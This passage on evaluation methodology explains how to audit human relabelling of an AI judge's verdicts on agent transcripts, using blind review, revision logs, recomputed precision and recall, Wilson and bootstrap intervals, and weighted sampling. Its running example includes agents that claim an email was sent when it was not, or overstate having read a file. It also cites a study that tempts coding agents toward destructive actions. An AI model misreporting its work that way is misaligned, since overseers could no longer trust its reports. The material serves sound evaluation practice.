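Both explanations may be partly right. The second pass gave the physician more time as well as the pipeline's grade and reasoning, so we can't separate their effects. The physician spent only 20 seconds on each fact in the blind pass, which is too hasty for us to treat the result as the truth, and the later result doesn't independently confirm the pipeline's grade. A slower blind pass would have helped, because if the physician had noticed the calf findings without prompting, the pipeline could not have caused the change.

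Fox and colleagues report both figures, starting with the blind one. They call a clinician's judgement a measurement if the machine's verdict was hidden and an endorsement if it was visible. An endorsement means that the clinician checked the verdict and did not object.

Hiding the verdict doesn't bias the review against the automated system. In an earlier session, the same physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and another automated judge had reached opposite conclusions. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, without knowing which system had reached which conclusion.

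### The review in order

Before anyone opens a disputed transcript, the team should save a read-only copy of all 200 original labels. It should also save the evaluator's verdicts and reasoning, with the model and prompt that produced them. Later labels go in new columns and never overwrite old ones. Adeniji and colleagues' trace viewer similarly stores human corrections next to the automatic labels.

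The team then uses the original guidelines' definition of "fail" for the whole review. If reviewers find a gap, such as the one exposed by the half-read file, they note it for later but label the transcript under the existing wording.

Next, someone who isn't reviewing removes the evaluator's verdict and the original label from the transcripts. File names and running order can also reveal the verdict, so this person assigns new IDs and shuffles the transcripts. Fox and colleagues used an automated check to confirm that nothing on the physician's screen varied with the hidden grade.

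Reviewers need the complete transcript. In the earlier session by Fox and colleagues, most items in one set showed only the relevant part of a clinical note, and the physician declined to answer two of the items because the rest of the note was missing. Reviewers should also be able to answer "unclear". The team then keeps the original label and counts the case separately.

Hiding the labels achieves little if the reviewer knows how the team chose the transcripts. All 14 transcripts in the example are false positives, so a reviewer who knows this also knows both hidden labels. Reviewing both kinds of disagreement can still leave the labels easy to guess if one kind is much more common. In the AI Security Leaderboard's blind review, 74 of the 84 disputed responses were misses, so a reviewer who knew this could have guessed both hidden labels correctly 88% of the time by assuming every response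 was a miss.

The team therefore mixes in undisputed cases. From the 200 transcripts, it could take all 22 disputed ones, the 22 that both the evaluator and the labellers marked as failing, and 22 drawn at random from the 156 that both marked as passing. Only a third of these 66 are disputed, and the team need not tell the reviewer that proportion. Adeniji and colleagues did something similar with 60 events from their traces. A detector had flagged half of the events, and the researchers shuffled all 60 and hid the flags.

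The undisputed transcripts are more than camouflage. If the reviewer passes one that both the evaluator and the labellers had failed, the team records that change like any other, and the evaluator loses a true positive. The review can now lower the evaluator's precision as well as raise it. The team can also compare how often the reviewer changes disputed and undisputed labels. If the reviewer changes about as many of each, the disputes are no better than other cases at finding labelling mistakes, and the reviewer may simply have a different standard from the labellers. (Because the agreed passes come from a random draw, the team can also use them to estimate errors among the transcripts nobody reread.)

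The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the original labels, since the first labeller may remember a transcript and defend the old answer, or accept the flag out of embarrassment. A new reviewer can be wrong too. For 18% of disputed sentences in the from-scratch group, the independent judge in the study by Thakur and colleagues chose a label that neither GPT-4o nor the original human had given. Adding a second blind reviewer lets the team see how much the answers depend on the reviewer. Two reviewers who have both seen the flag are less useful because, as Beck and colleagues note, agreement among annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestions.

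For each transcript, the reviewer records the reason for the label and the place in the transcript that supports it. The team needs reasons only for changed labels, but it asks for them on every transcript because reviewers working blind don't know which of their labels are changes. Requiring an explanation only for changes would also make it easier to agree with the existing label than to depart from it.

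The team shows the evaluator's reasoning only after locking the blind labels. In the multilingual annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators similarly make their own judgements before they see the model's outputs. An expert then reviews a subset chosen mainly for its disagreements. This order protects the first judgement from anchoring, but the model's output still influences which labels the expert reopens.

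In the later pass, the reviewer records a second label next to the blind one. The team should include some transcripts on which the blind label already matched the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator may have flagged one of these because it misread the log, and a reviewer who notices the error may reconsider the blind label.

Suppose a new reviewer, working blind, marks six of the 14 disputed cases as failures and confirms the 22 agreed ones. Precision on the blind labels is 28/36, or 77.8%. After reading the evaluator's reasoning, the reviewer marks another four as failures, which raises precision to the 88.9% seen earlier. This second pass adds 11.1 points, enough to put the evaluator above the team's 80% threshold.

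Those four changes may still be right. If the evaluator's reasoning cites a particular line in the log, the team can ask another person to read the transcript with that line marked, without revealing the evaluator's verdict or argument. If this person also fails the transcript, the line is probably good evidence. If only people who have read the evaluator's argument fail it, persuasion is the more likely explanation for the changed labels.

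### What it costs, and what a team can repair

The table is based on an assumed reading time of ten minutes per transcript. At that rate, the original review of 14 transcripts would have taken 2 hours 20 minutes, and a blind review of all 66 would take 11 hours.

| Step | Cost | If the team skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | Saving a file | Search backups and the labelling tool's history |
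| Fix the definition of "fail" | A meeting, and some borderline cases left alone for now | Check each change against the old guidelines; undo changes of definition or apply them to all 200 |
| Hide the verdict and original label | An hour or two of preparation | Ask a new reviewer to relabel blind, since the first can't forget the verdicts |
| Mix in undisputed cases | 44 extra transcripts, or 7 hours 20 minutes | Give a new reviewer a mixed set, or disclose that every case was disputed |
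| Use a different reviewer | Training another person | Have someone new relabel the changed cases, mixed with unchanged ones |
| Record reasons | A minute or two per transcript | Ask the reviewer soon, and mark the answers as written afterwards |
| Show the reasoning later | A second reading of some transcripts | Get blind labels from someone who hasn't seen the reasoning |

Most of these repairs need only a new reviewer and some time, but relabelling can't recreate lost original labels. The team may still be able to recover the original scores if it knows how many labels changed in each direction and that only disputed cases changed. In the example, moving ten cases from true positives back to false positives restores the first confusion matrix, but it doesn't show which ten transcripts were relabelled, so nobody can check those changes.

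The team in the example skipped the blind review, but it can still run one. If 11 hours is too much, it could give a new reviewer the 14 disputed flags and 14 of the 22 agreed ones, which would take 4 hours 40 minutes. This checks only precision, and it works only if the reviewer doesn't know that the evaluator flagged all 28. The reviewer might guess this if every transcript looks suspicious, so adding a few that the evaluator passed would be worth the time.

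### A minimal revision log

The log needs one row for every transcript in the review, including those whose labels don't change. The person who prepared the transcripts fills in the fields that the reviewer must not see yet. The entries below, for the unsent email and the half-read file, have the fields down the side.

| Field | Unsent email | Half-read file |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript ID | 041 | 112 |
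| Why it was included | Disputed | Disputed |
| Original label, labeller and date | Pass, A, 3 March | Pass, B, 3 March |
| Evaluator's verdict and version | Fail, prompt 4 | Fail, prompt 4 |
| Version of the guidelines | 1 | 1 |
| Blind label, reviewer and date | Fail, C, 20 March | Pass, C, 20 March |
| Reason and place in the transcript | Step 9 says the email was sent; the log has no attempt to send it | Step 6 opens half the file; the guidelines don't cover exaggeration |
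| Label after reading the evaluator's reasoning | Fail | Fail |
| Reason for any further change | None | "Gone through" implies the whole file |
| Kind of change | Corrected mistake | New definition |

In the first case, the reviewer found the mistake without help. In the second, the reviewer changed the label only after reading the evaluator's reasoning, and the change depends on a definition that the team hasn't yet adopted. A log with only the old and new labels would show both transcripts simply as changed from pass to fail.

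On the form that Ishita and colleagues used, annotators also marked each decision as easy or difficult. The share marked difficult ranged from 31% to 85% across annotators, so the rating may depend as much on the annotator as on the case. A team could add this field to help find borderline transcripts, but a written reason is more useful to someone checking the change later.

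## Recomputing the results with original labels, revised labels and revised cases removed

With the original labels saved and every change logged, the team can score the same 200 verdicts three times: against the original labels, against the revised labels, and with the revised cases removed (an exclusion analysis). After a one-sided review, the exclusion analysis is a much weaker check than it seems, even though it doesn't depend on the old or new labels of the revised cases.

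### The three calculations

Let r be the number of false positives whose labels the reviewers changed to fail, which is 10 in the running example. TP, FP, FN and TN are the counts on the original labels.

| | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | TP / (TP + FP) | TP / (TP + FN) | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Revised labels | (TP + r) / (TP + FP) | (TP + r) / (TP + FN + r) | (FP − r) / (FP + TN − r) |
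| Revised cases removed | TP / (TP + FP − r) | TP / (TP + FN) | (FP − r) / (FP + TN − r) |

For the 200 transcripts, these give:

| | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 61.1% (22/36) | 73.3% (22/30) | 8.2% (14/170) |
| Revised labels | 88.9% (32/36) | 80.0% (32/40) | 2.5% (4/160) |
| Revised cases removed | 84.6% (22/26) | 73.3% (22/30) | 2.5% (4/160) |

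For any value of r, the recall in the bottom row equals the recall on the original labels, and the false-positive rate equals the rate on the revised labels. The ten transcripts were originally labelled as passes, so they didn't count towards the original recall, and removing them restores that figure. After the reviewers changed them to fails, they no longer counted towards the false-positive rate, so removing them doesn't change it.

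The false-positive rate was 2.5% on the revised labels and 2.5% with the revised cases removed. This match is no evidence that the changes were right, though a team could easily present it as a robustness check. The two rates would also have matched if the reviewers had chosen the ten labels at random.

Removing the revised cases gives a new figure only for precision, and it takes back just 4.3 of the 27.8 points that precision gained from the revised labels. The share of the gain that remains is TP / (TP + FP − r), where TP and FP are counted with the original labels and r is the number of revised cases. This share equals the precision after removal, which is 84.6% here, so a higher precision after removal means that removal has undone less of the gain.

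### Why removing the cases does not remove the influence

On the original labels, all ten revised cases were errors by the evaluator, so removing them deletes ten of its 14 false positives and none of its correct verdicts. If a review covers both false positives and misses, excluding the revised cases still removes only errors, because the review can change only cases that counted against the evaluator. Exclusion can therefore never make a score worse than it was on the original labels.

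Removing the revised cases doesn't protect against bad reviewers either. If a reviewer had decided by coin flip and changed seven of the 14 labels, precision after removing those cases would be 22/29, or 75.9%, almost 15 points above the original figure. A reviewer who always sided with the evaluator would change all 14, and precision would then be 22/22, or 100%.

The three figures calculated without the ten revised transcripts cannot all hold for the full 200. Leaving flags out of a percentage has the same effect as assuming that they would have matched the labels as often as the remaining flags did, so the precision of 84.6% holds for all 200 only if about 8.5 of the ten revisions were right. The recall of 73.3% holds only if none of them was right, and the false-positive rate of 2.5% holds only if all ten were.

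The two matches no longer hold when the reviewer also reads undisputed cases, as in the mixed blind review. If the reviewer changes six disputed flags to fail and two of the 22 agreed flags to pass, the false-positive rate is 6.0% on the revised labels (10/166) and 4.9% after exclusion (8/164). Recall after exclusion is 71.4% (20/28), below the original 73.3%, because exclusion now removes two of the evaluator's correct flags as well as six of its errors.

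A team may still have good reason to leave out a transcript that nobody can label with confidence. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), which tests methods for finding benchmark questions that have leaked into training data, reports precision without the uncertain pairs and a conservative figure that counts them all as false positives. If the team in the example classed its ten revised cases as uncertain, the first figure would be the 84.6% from exclusion and the second would be the original 61.1%. The researchers applied their precision target of 0.90 to the conservative figure. They set this rule before reviewing any labels and said they would report a failure if no setting met the target.

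### When the reviewers change misses to passes

Reviewers may instead check cases that humans failed and the evaluator passed. If they change m of these labels to pass, precision doesn't change, and recall becomes TP / (TP + FN − m) whether the revised cases are kept or removed. The false-positive rate falls to FP / (FP + TN + m) with the revised labels and returns to its original value when the revised cases are removed.

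Suppose the team had reread the 8 misses instead of the 14 false positives, and had changed three of them.

| | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 61.1% | 73.3% (22/30) | 8.2% (14/170) |
| Revised labels | 61.1% | 81.5% (22/27) | 8.1% (14/173) |
| Revised cases removed | 61.1% | 81.5% (22/27) | 8.2% (14/170) |

This time recall has to match, and the match would tell the team nothing about the three changes.

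*Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) reports a correction of this kind. The paper uses an image-recognition pipeline to check official registries of rooftop solar panels. The researchers sampled 250 registered systems that the pipeline had missed and checked whether the image showed a rooftop system at each location. Excluding the locations without one, and extrapolating to all of the pipeline's misses, raised recall from 0.596 to 0.612, which corresponds to about one invalid location for every 15 misses.

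The correction covers only misses, so it could only raise recall. It is probably still fair, because a registered location where the pipeline found panels very likely had them, and checking its successes would have removed few points. The increase in recall is also small. Agreement between an evaluator and human labels on transcripts doesn't give the same assurance, because labellers and evaluators can make the same mistakes.

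In the same paper, people relabelled a whole sample of detections instead of only the disputed ones. This blind second labelling of 40 detections in one French department raised measured precision from 17.5% to 27.5%. The two sets of labels agreed on 80% of the detections, so eight labels must have changed, six in the pipeline's favour and two against it.

### How many of the revisions have to be right

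Exclusion treats the ten revisions as a block. A more useful question is how many of them have to be right for a particular claim to hold. Let x be that number, and take the other 190 labels as correct for now, though they may contain errors that nobody has looked for. Then:

- precision is at least p if x ≥ p(TP + FP) − TP;
- recall is at least q if x ≥ [q(TP + FN) − TP] / (1 − q);
- the false-positive rate is at most f if x ≥ [FP − f(FP + TN)] / (1 − f).

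The team wants precision of at least 80%. Suppose it also wants to claim a false-positive rate of at most 5% and recall of at least 75%. The formulas give 6.8, 5.8 and 2, so at least seven, six and two revisions, respectively, must be correct for these claims to hold.

| Revisions that are right | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 73.3% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 66.7% | **75.0%** | 7.1% |
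| 6 | 77.8% | 77.8% | **4.9%** |
| 7 | **80.6%** | 78.4% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 88.9% | 80.0% | 2.5% |

(Bold marks the first row in which a claim holds.)

Removing the revised cases makes the safest of the three claims appear false and the riskiest appear true. Precision is then 84.6% and the false-positive rate is 2.5%, so both of those claims appear to hold, although they depend on most of the revisions being right. Recall is 73.3%, so the recall claim appears to fail, although it requires only two of the ten revisions to be correct.

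The team needs only seven of the ten revisions to hold up under a blind reading, so it doesn't have to settle every disputed transcript. It can start with the clearest revisions, such as the one about the email the agent never sent. If a blind reviewer confirms only six, the claims about recall and the false-positive rate still hold, but the claim about precision doesn't.

If nobody can tell which revisions are right, the team can still estimate how reliable they are. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) uses a method of this kind. The paper tests whether remedies for failing AI agents work better when they fit the cause of the failure, so its results depend on labels for those causes. The researchers measured how often a second labelling differed from the first. They then drew 2,000 new sets of labels at random with those error rates and recalculated the results for each set,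 keeping all the cases in the analysis.

With only ten uncertain labels, we can calculate the answer without a simulation. The precision claim holds if at least seven of the ten revisions are right. If each revision independently has an 80% chance of being right, the probability of that is 88%. If the chance is 60%, the probability falls to 38%. These results are only as reliable as the error rate we assume. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, a language model proposed the second label for each of 200 cases and the author accepted every proposal, so that check may not have been very independent.

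### Comparing two evaluators when the team reviewed only one

A one-sided review can distort a comparison between evaluators more than it distorts a single evaluator's score. Suppose the evaluator discussed so far is A, and the team is also considering evaluator B. B flags 30 of the same 200 transcripts. Under the original labels, 22 of its flags are true positives and 8 are false positives. Three of those 8 are among the ten transcripts whose labels the team changed after rereading A's flags. A didn't flag the other five, so nobody has reread them.

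| | A: precision | B: precision | A: recall | B: recall | A: false-positive rate | B: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 61.1% (22/36) | 73.3% (22/30) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Revised labels | 88.9% (32/36) | 83.3% (25/30) | 80.0% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Revised cases removed | 84.6% (22/26) | 81.5% (22/27) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% |

On the original labels, B's precision is 12 points higher than A's, its recall is the same and it has fewer false positives. On the revised labels, A is ahead on all three measures. Removing the revised cases makes recall equal again, but A stays ahead on precision and false positives because ten of its false positives are removed and only three of B's.

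B's recall falls by almost 11 points, although nobody looked for its mistakes, because seven of the ten new fails are transcripts that only A had flagged. If the revisions are right, B did miss those seven. But the team did not reread B's other five false positives, where the labellers may also have overlooked something. If the team reread them and changed two to fail, B's precision would be 27/30 (90.0%), again higher than A's. B would also lead by 88.0% to 84.6% with all the revised cases removed.

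The team should therefore have a reviewer reread every case where either evaluator disagrees with the original label, without telling the reviewer which evaluator flagged it. Li and colleagues did this for GPT-6 and the inexpensive judge JEV. In HaluEval, one of their benchmarks, a judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. On 240 of its answers, JEV's accuracy was 87.5% and GPT-6's was 86.7% under the original labels. After the human review changed 28 labels, GPT-6 led, with 98.3% to JEV's 95.8%.

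That reversal is more convincing than the one in the invented example, because the researchers reviewed every answer that either judge got wrong. The 95% interval for GPT-6's lead on the human labels runs from 0.4 to 5.0 points. Li and colleagues still call the corrected figures "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy".

The paper does not report results without the 28 relabelled answers, but we can calculate them from its counts. GPT-6 would score 98.1% and JEV 97.2%. JEV scores higher with these answers removed than on the corrected labels because it had agreed with a faulty label on four of them, and those four count as errors once the labels are corrected.

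Rereading only the cases on which A and B differ would show which evaluator is right more often overall, because a case on which they agree adds equally to both totals. Comparing their precision also requires knowing how many of the flags they share are real fails. A flagged 36 cases and B flagged 30, so a real fail that both flagged adds 1/36 to A's precision and 1/30 to B's.

*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) makes the same point about F1, a score that combines precision and recall. However, a team may not need to label every case on which the classifiers agree. The researchers tested a procedure on saved predictions from 36 experiments of 500 cases each. It used labels for the cases on which two classifiers differed, then added labels for some of the others until it could choose between the classifiers. It needed about 121 labels per comparison on average, or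 about 75 if the user would accept a classifier up to 0.01 worse in F1. In the second version, the average ranged from 14 to 188 labels across experiments.

### Allowing for the small number of cases

All of these percentages come from one set of 200 transcripts, and another 200 would have given somewhat different ones. For a single rate, a Wilson interval is a good way to show this uncertainty. If k of n cases match and p = k/n, the 95% interval is

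[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The more familiar interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable with small counts. If all 36 flags matched, it would run from 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 90% to 100%.

| | Original labels | Revised labels | Revised cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 45–75% | 75–96% | 66–94% |
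| Recall | 56–86% | 65–90% | 56–86% |
| False-positive rate | 5–13% | 1–6% | 1–6% |

Even if all ten revisions are right, the data are compatible with a precision of 75%. The whole interval would lie above the team's 80% threshold only if at least 34 of the 36 flags were real fails. Intervals this wide are normal for such small counts. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports that a table-accuracy score fell in 13 of 16 cases after a system acted on feedback that conflicted with the reference answer. That is 81.2%, with a Wilson interval from 57.0% to 93.4%.

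The intervals account for chance variation in which transcripts the team sampled, but they are calculated as if every label were correct. An interval around 88.9% therefore doesn't reflect the possibility that some revisions were wrong, so the team also needs to know how many were correct.

Wilson intervals are also the wrong tool for comparing two rows of the results, because the same transcripts and most of the same labels appear in both. For differences, the team can use a bootstrap over cases:

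1. Give each transcript one row that holds A's verdict, B's verdict, the original label and the revised label.
2. Draw 200 rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some transcripts appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate both scores on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

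Drawing whole rows means that both scores are computed on the same transcripts. Precision rose by 27.8 points from the original to the revised labels, with an interval of roughly 13 to 42 points. The team could expect a gain in this range on another 200 transcripts if the same reviewers handled them in the same way. The gain can't be negative, however poor the reviewers are, so an interval well above zero doesn't show that the changes were sound.

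Comparing A and B also requires an assumption about how far their flags overlap. Suppose they share 18 true positives, in addition to the three revised transcripts that both flagged. A standard approximation to the bootstrap then puts A's precision between 29 points below B's and 4 points above it on the original labels, and between 10 points below and 22 points above on the revised labels. Neither ranking is reliable, so the team would need more transcripts to choose between the evaluators even if no label were in dispute.

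Some transcripts may be related, for example because the agent attempted the same task several times. The team should then resample whole tasks instead of single transcripts, since ten attempts at one task carry less information than ten separate tasks. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of whether the numbers in papers written by AI agents match the underlying results, resamples whole papers for this reason. It also gives Clopper–Pearson intervals for precision, which are somewhat wider than Wilson intervals.

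### What other studies removed, and how they chose it

Several papers from 2026 report their results with and without questionable cases. These checks vary widely in how informative they are, depending largely on whether the researchers used the tested system's output to help choose which cases to remove.

In *Beyond fabrication*, it did not. Two people labelled each claim, and the researchers left their disagreements unresolved. They report the main results on the first annotator's labels, then repeat the analysis on only those claims where both annotators agreed. This removes claims that people found hard to judge, whether the system had got them right or wrong. The remaining claims are probably easier than average, so the scores may still be too high, but the cause is the difficulty of the material. (The researchers had also found four of the first annotator's labels that broke the written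 rules, which is a good reason not to rely on that annotator alone.)

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) also removed cases, for a reason unrelated to the verdicts. The study tested whether language-model judges detect that an answer cites a technical standard which a later document has replaced. When given a record of replacements that lacked the relevant entry, all four judges caught fewer of these errors than they did from the documents alone. In two of the 24 test cases, the later document's title named the old one, which gave the answer away. With those two cases removed, every judge still missed some errors it had caught from the documents alone, and caught no new ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the number of newly missed errors fell from eight to seven. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases where the outcome changed, gives p = 0.016 for seven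 losses and no gains, about the chance that seven coin tosses all land the same way.

The same paper includes a case study on Indian solar regulations, for which an AI assistant drafted the answer key. Human checkers reached a different outcome from the draft on 18 of 60 candidate cases, and the researchers dropped all 18 before finalising the test set. They still thought the remaining key was too weak to support any of the paper's findings, so they presented the case study only as a description.

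*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) measures how accurately language models fill in the fields of a citation. Software scored 94.1% of the fields by matching text, and a language-model judge scored the rest. The paper reports two checks of very different strength. In one, the researchers left out every field the judge had scored, and accuracy rose for all the models while their ranking stayed the same. The ranking could have changed, so this is evidence that it doesn't depend on the judge.

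For the other check, a person relabelled 521 of the fields that the judge had scored and disagreed with it on 102. Substituting the human labels moved overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. But the judge scored only 5.9% of all fields, and the person relabelled 15% of those, or about 0.9% of the total. Changing 102 labels could move overall accuracy by at most about 0.17 points, whichever labels were right. If the person and the judge disagreed as often on the rest of the judged fields, substituting human labels for all of them could move overall accuracy by as much as 1.2 points.

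Removing cases can also affect the groups in a comparison unequally. In *VERDICT* (2026), a chemist checked 400 machine-generated labels for drawings of molecules, half from a more trusted tier and half from a less trusted one, without knowing which tier each label came from. Precision was 99.5% in the more trusted tier and 95.8% in the less trusted one, not counting labels the chemist could not score. These unscoreable labels were nine times as common in the less trusted tier, so excluding them favored that tier. This did not change the ranking, because counting them as wrong would only widen the gap.

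Researchers can also count every questionable case against their own conclusion instead of removing it. Rodrigues (2026) did this in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, which tested whether AI agents pick up false facts by reading each other's messages. Agents asserted false facts at a rate 0.0208 lower when they could read everything, a difference that could easily be chance. When Rodrigues counted as errors the six outputs open to a less favourable reading, the difference became an increase of 0.0042, but the interval, from −0.0196 to 0.0279, still showed no clear increase.

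In a later run, excluding unreadable replies counted against the study's conclusion. One combination of judge and prompt had shown an increase of 0.0246, but some of the judge's replies were too long and were cut off, and the scoring rule counted the missing answers as no error. With only the readable replies, the increase was 0.0552, so the cut-off replies could not explain the increase.

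## Auditing the cases that nobody re-examined

Of the 200 transcripts, 186 have not been reread, and all three sets of results depend on their labels. Any mistakes in those labels are the same in every set, so comparing the sets can't reveal them. Finding them requires rereading those transcripts, though a random sample may be enough to show how serious the problem is.

### Mistakes that recalculation can't find

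The unread transcripts fall into three groups, and a wrong label affects the scores differently in each.

| Evaluator and original label | Transcripts | Possible mistake | Effect on reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 156 | A real fail that both missed | Recall too high |
| Both fail | 22 | A real pass that both called a fail | Precision too high |
| Evaluator passes, labeller fails | 8 | A real pass that the labeller called a fail | Recall too low |

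If two of the 22 agreed fails were really passes, precision on the revised labels would drop from 88.9% to 83.3% (30/36), and recall from 80.0% to 78.9% (30/38).

Recall could be too high because of the 156 agreed passes or too low because of the eight apparent misses, and the existing labels don't show which effect is larger.

At ten minutes each, rereading the eight misses and the 22 agreed fails takes five hours, so the team may as well read all 30. A sample is most useful for the 156 agreed passes, which would take 26 hours to read in full.

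### Weighting the sample

Suppose the team draws 50 of the 156 agreed passes at random. If it has already run the mixed blind review, the 22 agreed passes from that review can count towards the 50, because the team drew those at random too. A blind reviewer reads the sample mixed in with the other 30 transcripts. The reviewer confirms the labels of all 30 but finds that two of the 50 agreed passes are fails. (We take the ten revisions as correct throughout.)

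It would be wrong to change those two labels and recompute recall as 32/42, or 76.2%. That treats the 106 agreed passes outside the sample as if someone had checked them. Each sampled transcript represents 156/50, or 3.12, transcripts, so the estimated number of missed fails is

156 × 2/50 = 6.24,

and the estimated recall is

32 / (32 + 8 + 6.24) = 69.2%.

This recall is below both the revised figure (80.0%) and the original (73.3%). Precision doesn't change, because the evaluator flagged none of these transcripts. The false-positive rate rises only from 2.5% to 2.6%.

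With only two fails among the 50, the estimate is imprecise. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for two in 50 is 0.5% to 13.7%, which corresponds to between about one and 21 missed fails, and to recall between about 52% and 79%. That interval is calculated as if the 50 came from a very large pool, but the team has read almost a third of the pool and knows that it contains at least two fails. Allowing for this narrows the range for these 200 transcripts to between two and 18 missed fails, and recall to between 55% and 76%. The wider interval is better for estimating how the evaluator would do on other transcripts of the same kind, although even that leaves out the chance variation in the other counts.

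If the team had skipped the eight apparent misses and three of them were really passes, the correct audited recall would have been 74.0%, not 69.2%. If all eight were passes, it would have been 83.7%. Auditing only the agreed passes can therefore understate the evaluator's recall.

The reviewer can also be wrong. When fails are rare, even a reviewer who wrongly fails only 2% of real passes will produce about one false fail in a sample of 50, which becomes three after weighting. A second person should read the two apparent fails mixed in with other transcripts from the sample. If they read only those two, the check could only lower the estimated number of missed fails.

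### How many transcripts to read

The best possible result is a sample with no fails. The table gives the largest number of missed fails reasonably compatible with that result, using a one-sided 95% limit and allowing for the size of the pool.

| Agreed passes read | Reading time | Missed fails, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 h 10 min | 16 | 57.1% |
| 50 | 8 h 20 min | 7 | 68.1% |
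| 75 | 12 h 30 min | 4 | 72.7% |
| 100 | 16 h 40 min | 2 | 76.2% |
| 156 | 26 h | 0 | 80.0% |

Zero errors in 50 would let the team claim a recall of at least 68%, but not the 80% measured on the revised labels. By the rule of three, if n cases chosen at random from a large pool contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which is 6% for n = 50.

The team can choose the sample size more easily by starting from its claim that recall is at least 75%. With 32 true positives and eight known misses, the claim is true only if the 156 agreed passes contain at most two missed fails. To rule out three or more with 95% confidence, the team would have to read 98 agreed passes and find no fails. In the example, it has already found two in 50, so the claim is true only if the other 106 contain none.

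A team with ten times as many transcripts doesn't need ten times the sample. If it checked 50 of its 1,560 agreed passes and found two fails, and the other counts were also ten times larger, the interval for recall would again run from about 52% to 79%. Until the team has read a large part of the pool, the width depends mainly on how many transcripts it reads, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule. Dubois and colleagues advise checking the cases that an evaluator didn't flag as well as those it did. They labelled 25% of their dataset to validate their refusal evaluator, and they list the right sample size as an open question.

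The team can sometimes learn more from the same reading time by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. Suppose the evaluator gives each transcript a suspicion score, and the team reads 30 of the 36 highest-scoring agreed passes and 20 of the other 120. If both fails come from the high-scoring group, the estimate is 36 × 2/30, or 2.4 missed fails, and recall is 75.5%. If one comes from each group, the estimate is 36 × 1/30 + 120 × 1/20, or 7.2, and recall is 67.8%. Each fail found in the thinly sampled group adds six missed fails to the estimate, so this design works best when missed fails tend to have high scores. If the evaluator can't detect a certain kind of failure, its scores won't help the team find it.

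### An audit of 1,400 agreed labels

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports an audit of this kind. CyberGym is a benchmark that asks AI agents to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. For each of its 1,507 tasks, Ding and Wu checked whether the description, the patch and the two program versions all concerned the same defect. A language model labelled every task twice, using the same prompt. The two labels matched for 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107.

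Agreement here means one model gave the same answer twice, which is weaker evidence than agreement between a person and an evaluator. The researchers therefore drew 90 of the 1,400 tasks at random within each category of label, and two reviewers independently labelled each one without seeing the model's labels or reports.

| Model's label | Tasks | Sampled | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
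| Fixed version still has a defect that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Description and patch both concern another defect | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Unrelated patch | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The review kept 88 labels and changed two. Both errors were among the 25 labels reviewed from one inconsistent category of 149, so the estimate is 149 × 2/25, or about 12 wrong labels, which is 0.85% of the 1,400. The unweighted error rate of 2/90, or 2.2%, is too high as an estimate for the 1,400 because the researchers deliberately sampled the inconsistent categories more heavily.

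Twelve is a rough figure. The exact confidence interval for two errors in 25 extends to 26%, or about 39 labels in that category alone. The uncertainty is more important in the largest category, where zero errors in 40 gives an upper limit of 7.5% by the rule of three, or 85 of the 1,134 tasks. The whole audit found 338 inconsistent tasks, so 85 more would matter. Ding and Wu don't claim that 0.85% is an upper bound, and they didn't subtract the estimated errors from their counts.

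The review also favored the existing labels. When a reviewer disagreed with the model's label, the researchers examined the task again before deciding. They did not re-examine tasks when the reviewer agreed, so this step could catch a reviewer's mistaken correction but not a wrong label that the reviewer had confirmed.

The two corrections changed the totals, but they were also useful because a team could look for the same errors elsewhere. In one, the model had judged the task by an incomplete patch, although the fixed program already contained a later repair. In the other, it had read a description as covering a function that the description didn't name.

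### A text search that missed three-quarters of its targets

Checking only the flags can be very misleading, as Dhuri (2026) found in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, which tested whether a page of written rules changes how AI coding agents behave. In one part of the study, 45 runs tempted agents to take a destructive action, and Dhuri wanted to know how often they asked a person for confirmation first. A regular expression, which searches text for set patterns, scanned each agent's final message and flagged seven runs.

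Dhuri checked those seven flags without knowing which version of the rules each agent had received, and confirmed them all, a precision of 100%. But the worksheet covered only flags that the search had raised, so the check couldn't have found cases the search missed. A later search with broader patterns found 22 more candidates, many of which used the phrase "decision needed from a person". Dhuri confirmed all 22, then reversed one after rereading it, which left 28 confirmed cases across both searches. The original search had found seven of them, a recall of 25%.

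The misses changed the comparison that the study was trying to make. We can work out the counts for each group of 15 runs from the figures in the paper:

| Runs in which the agent asked for confirmation | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first search and confirmed | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Final count | 11 | 8 | 9 |

Agents with the neutral file asked most often on the first count, and agents with no file asked most often on the final count. Neither difference is large enough to mean much with 15 runs per group. But anyone who stopped after the first check would have reported that agents rarely ask, when they asked in more than half of the runs.

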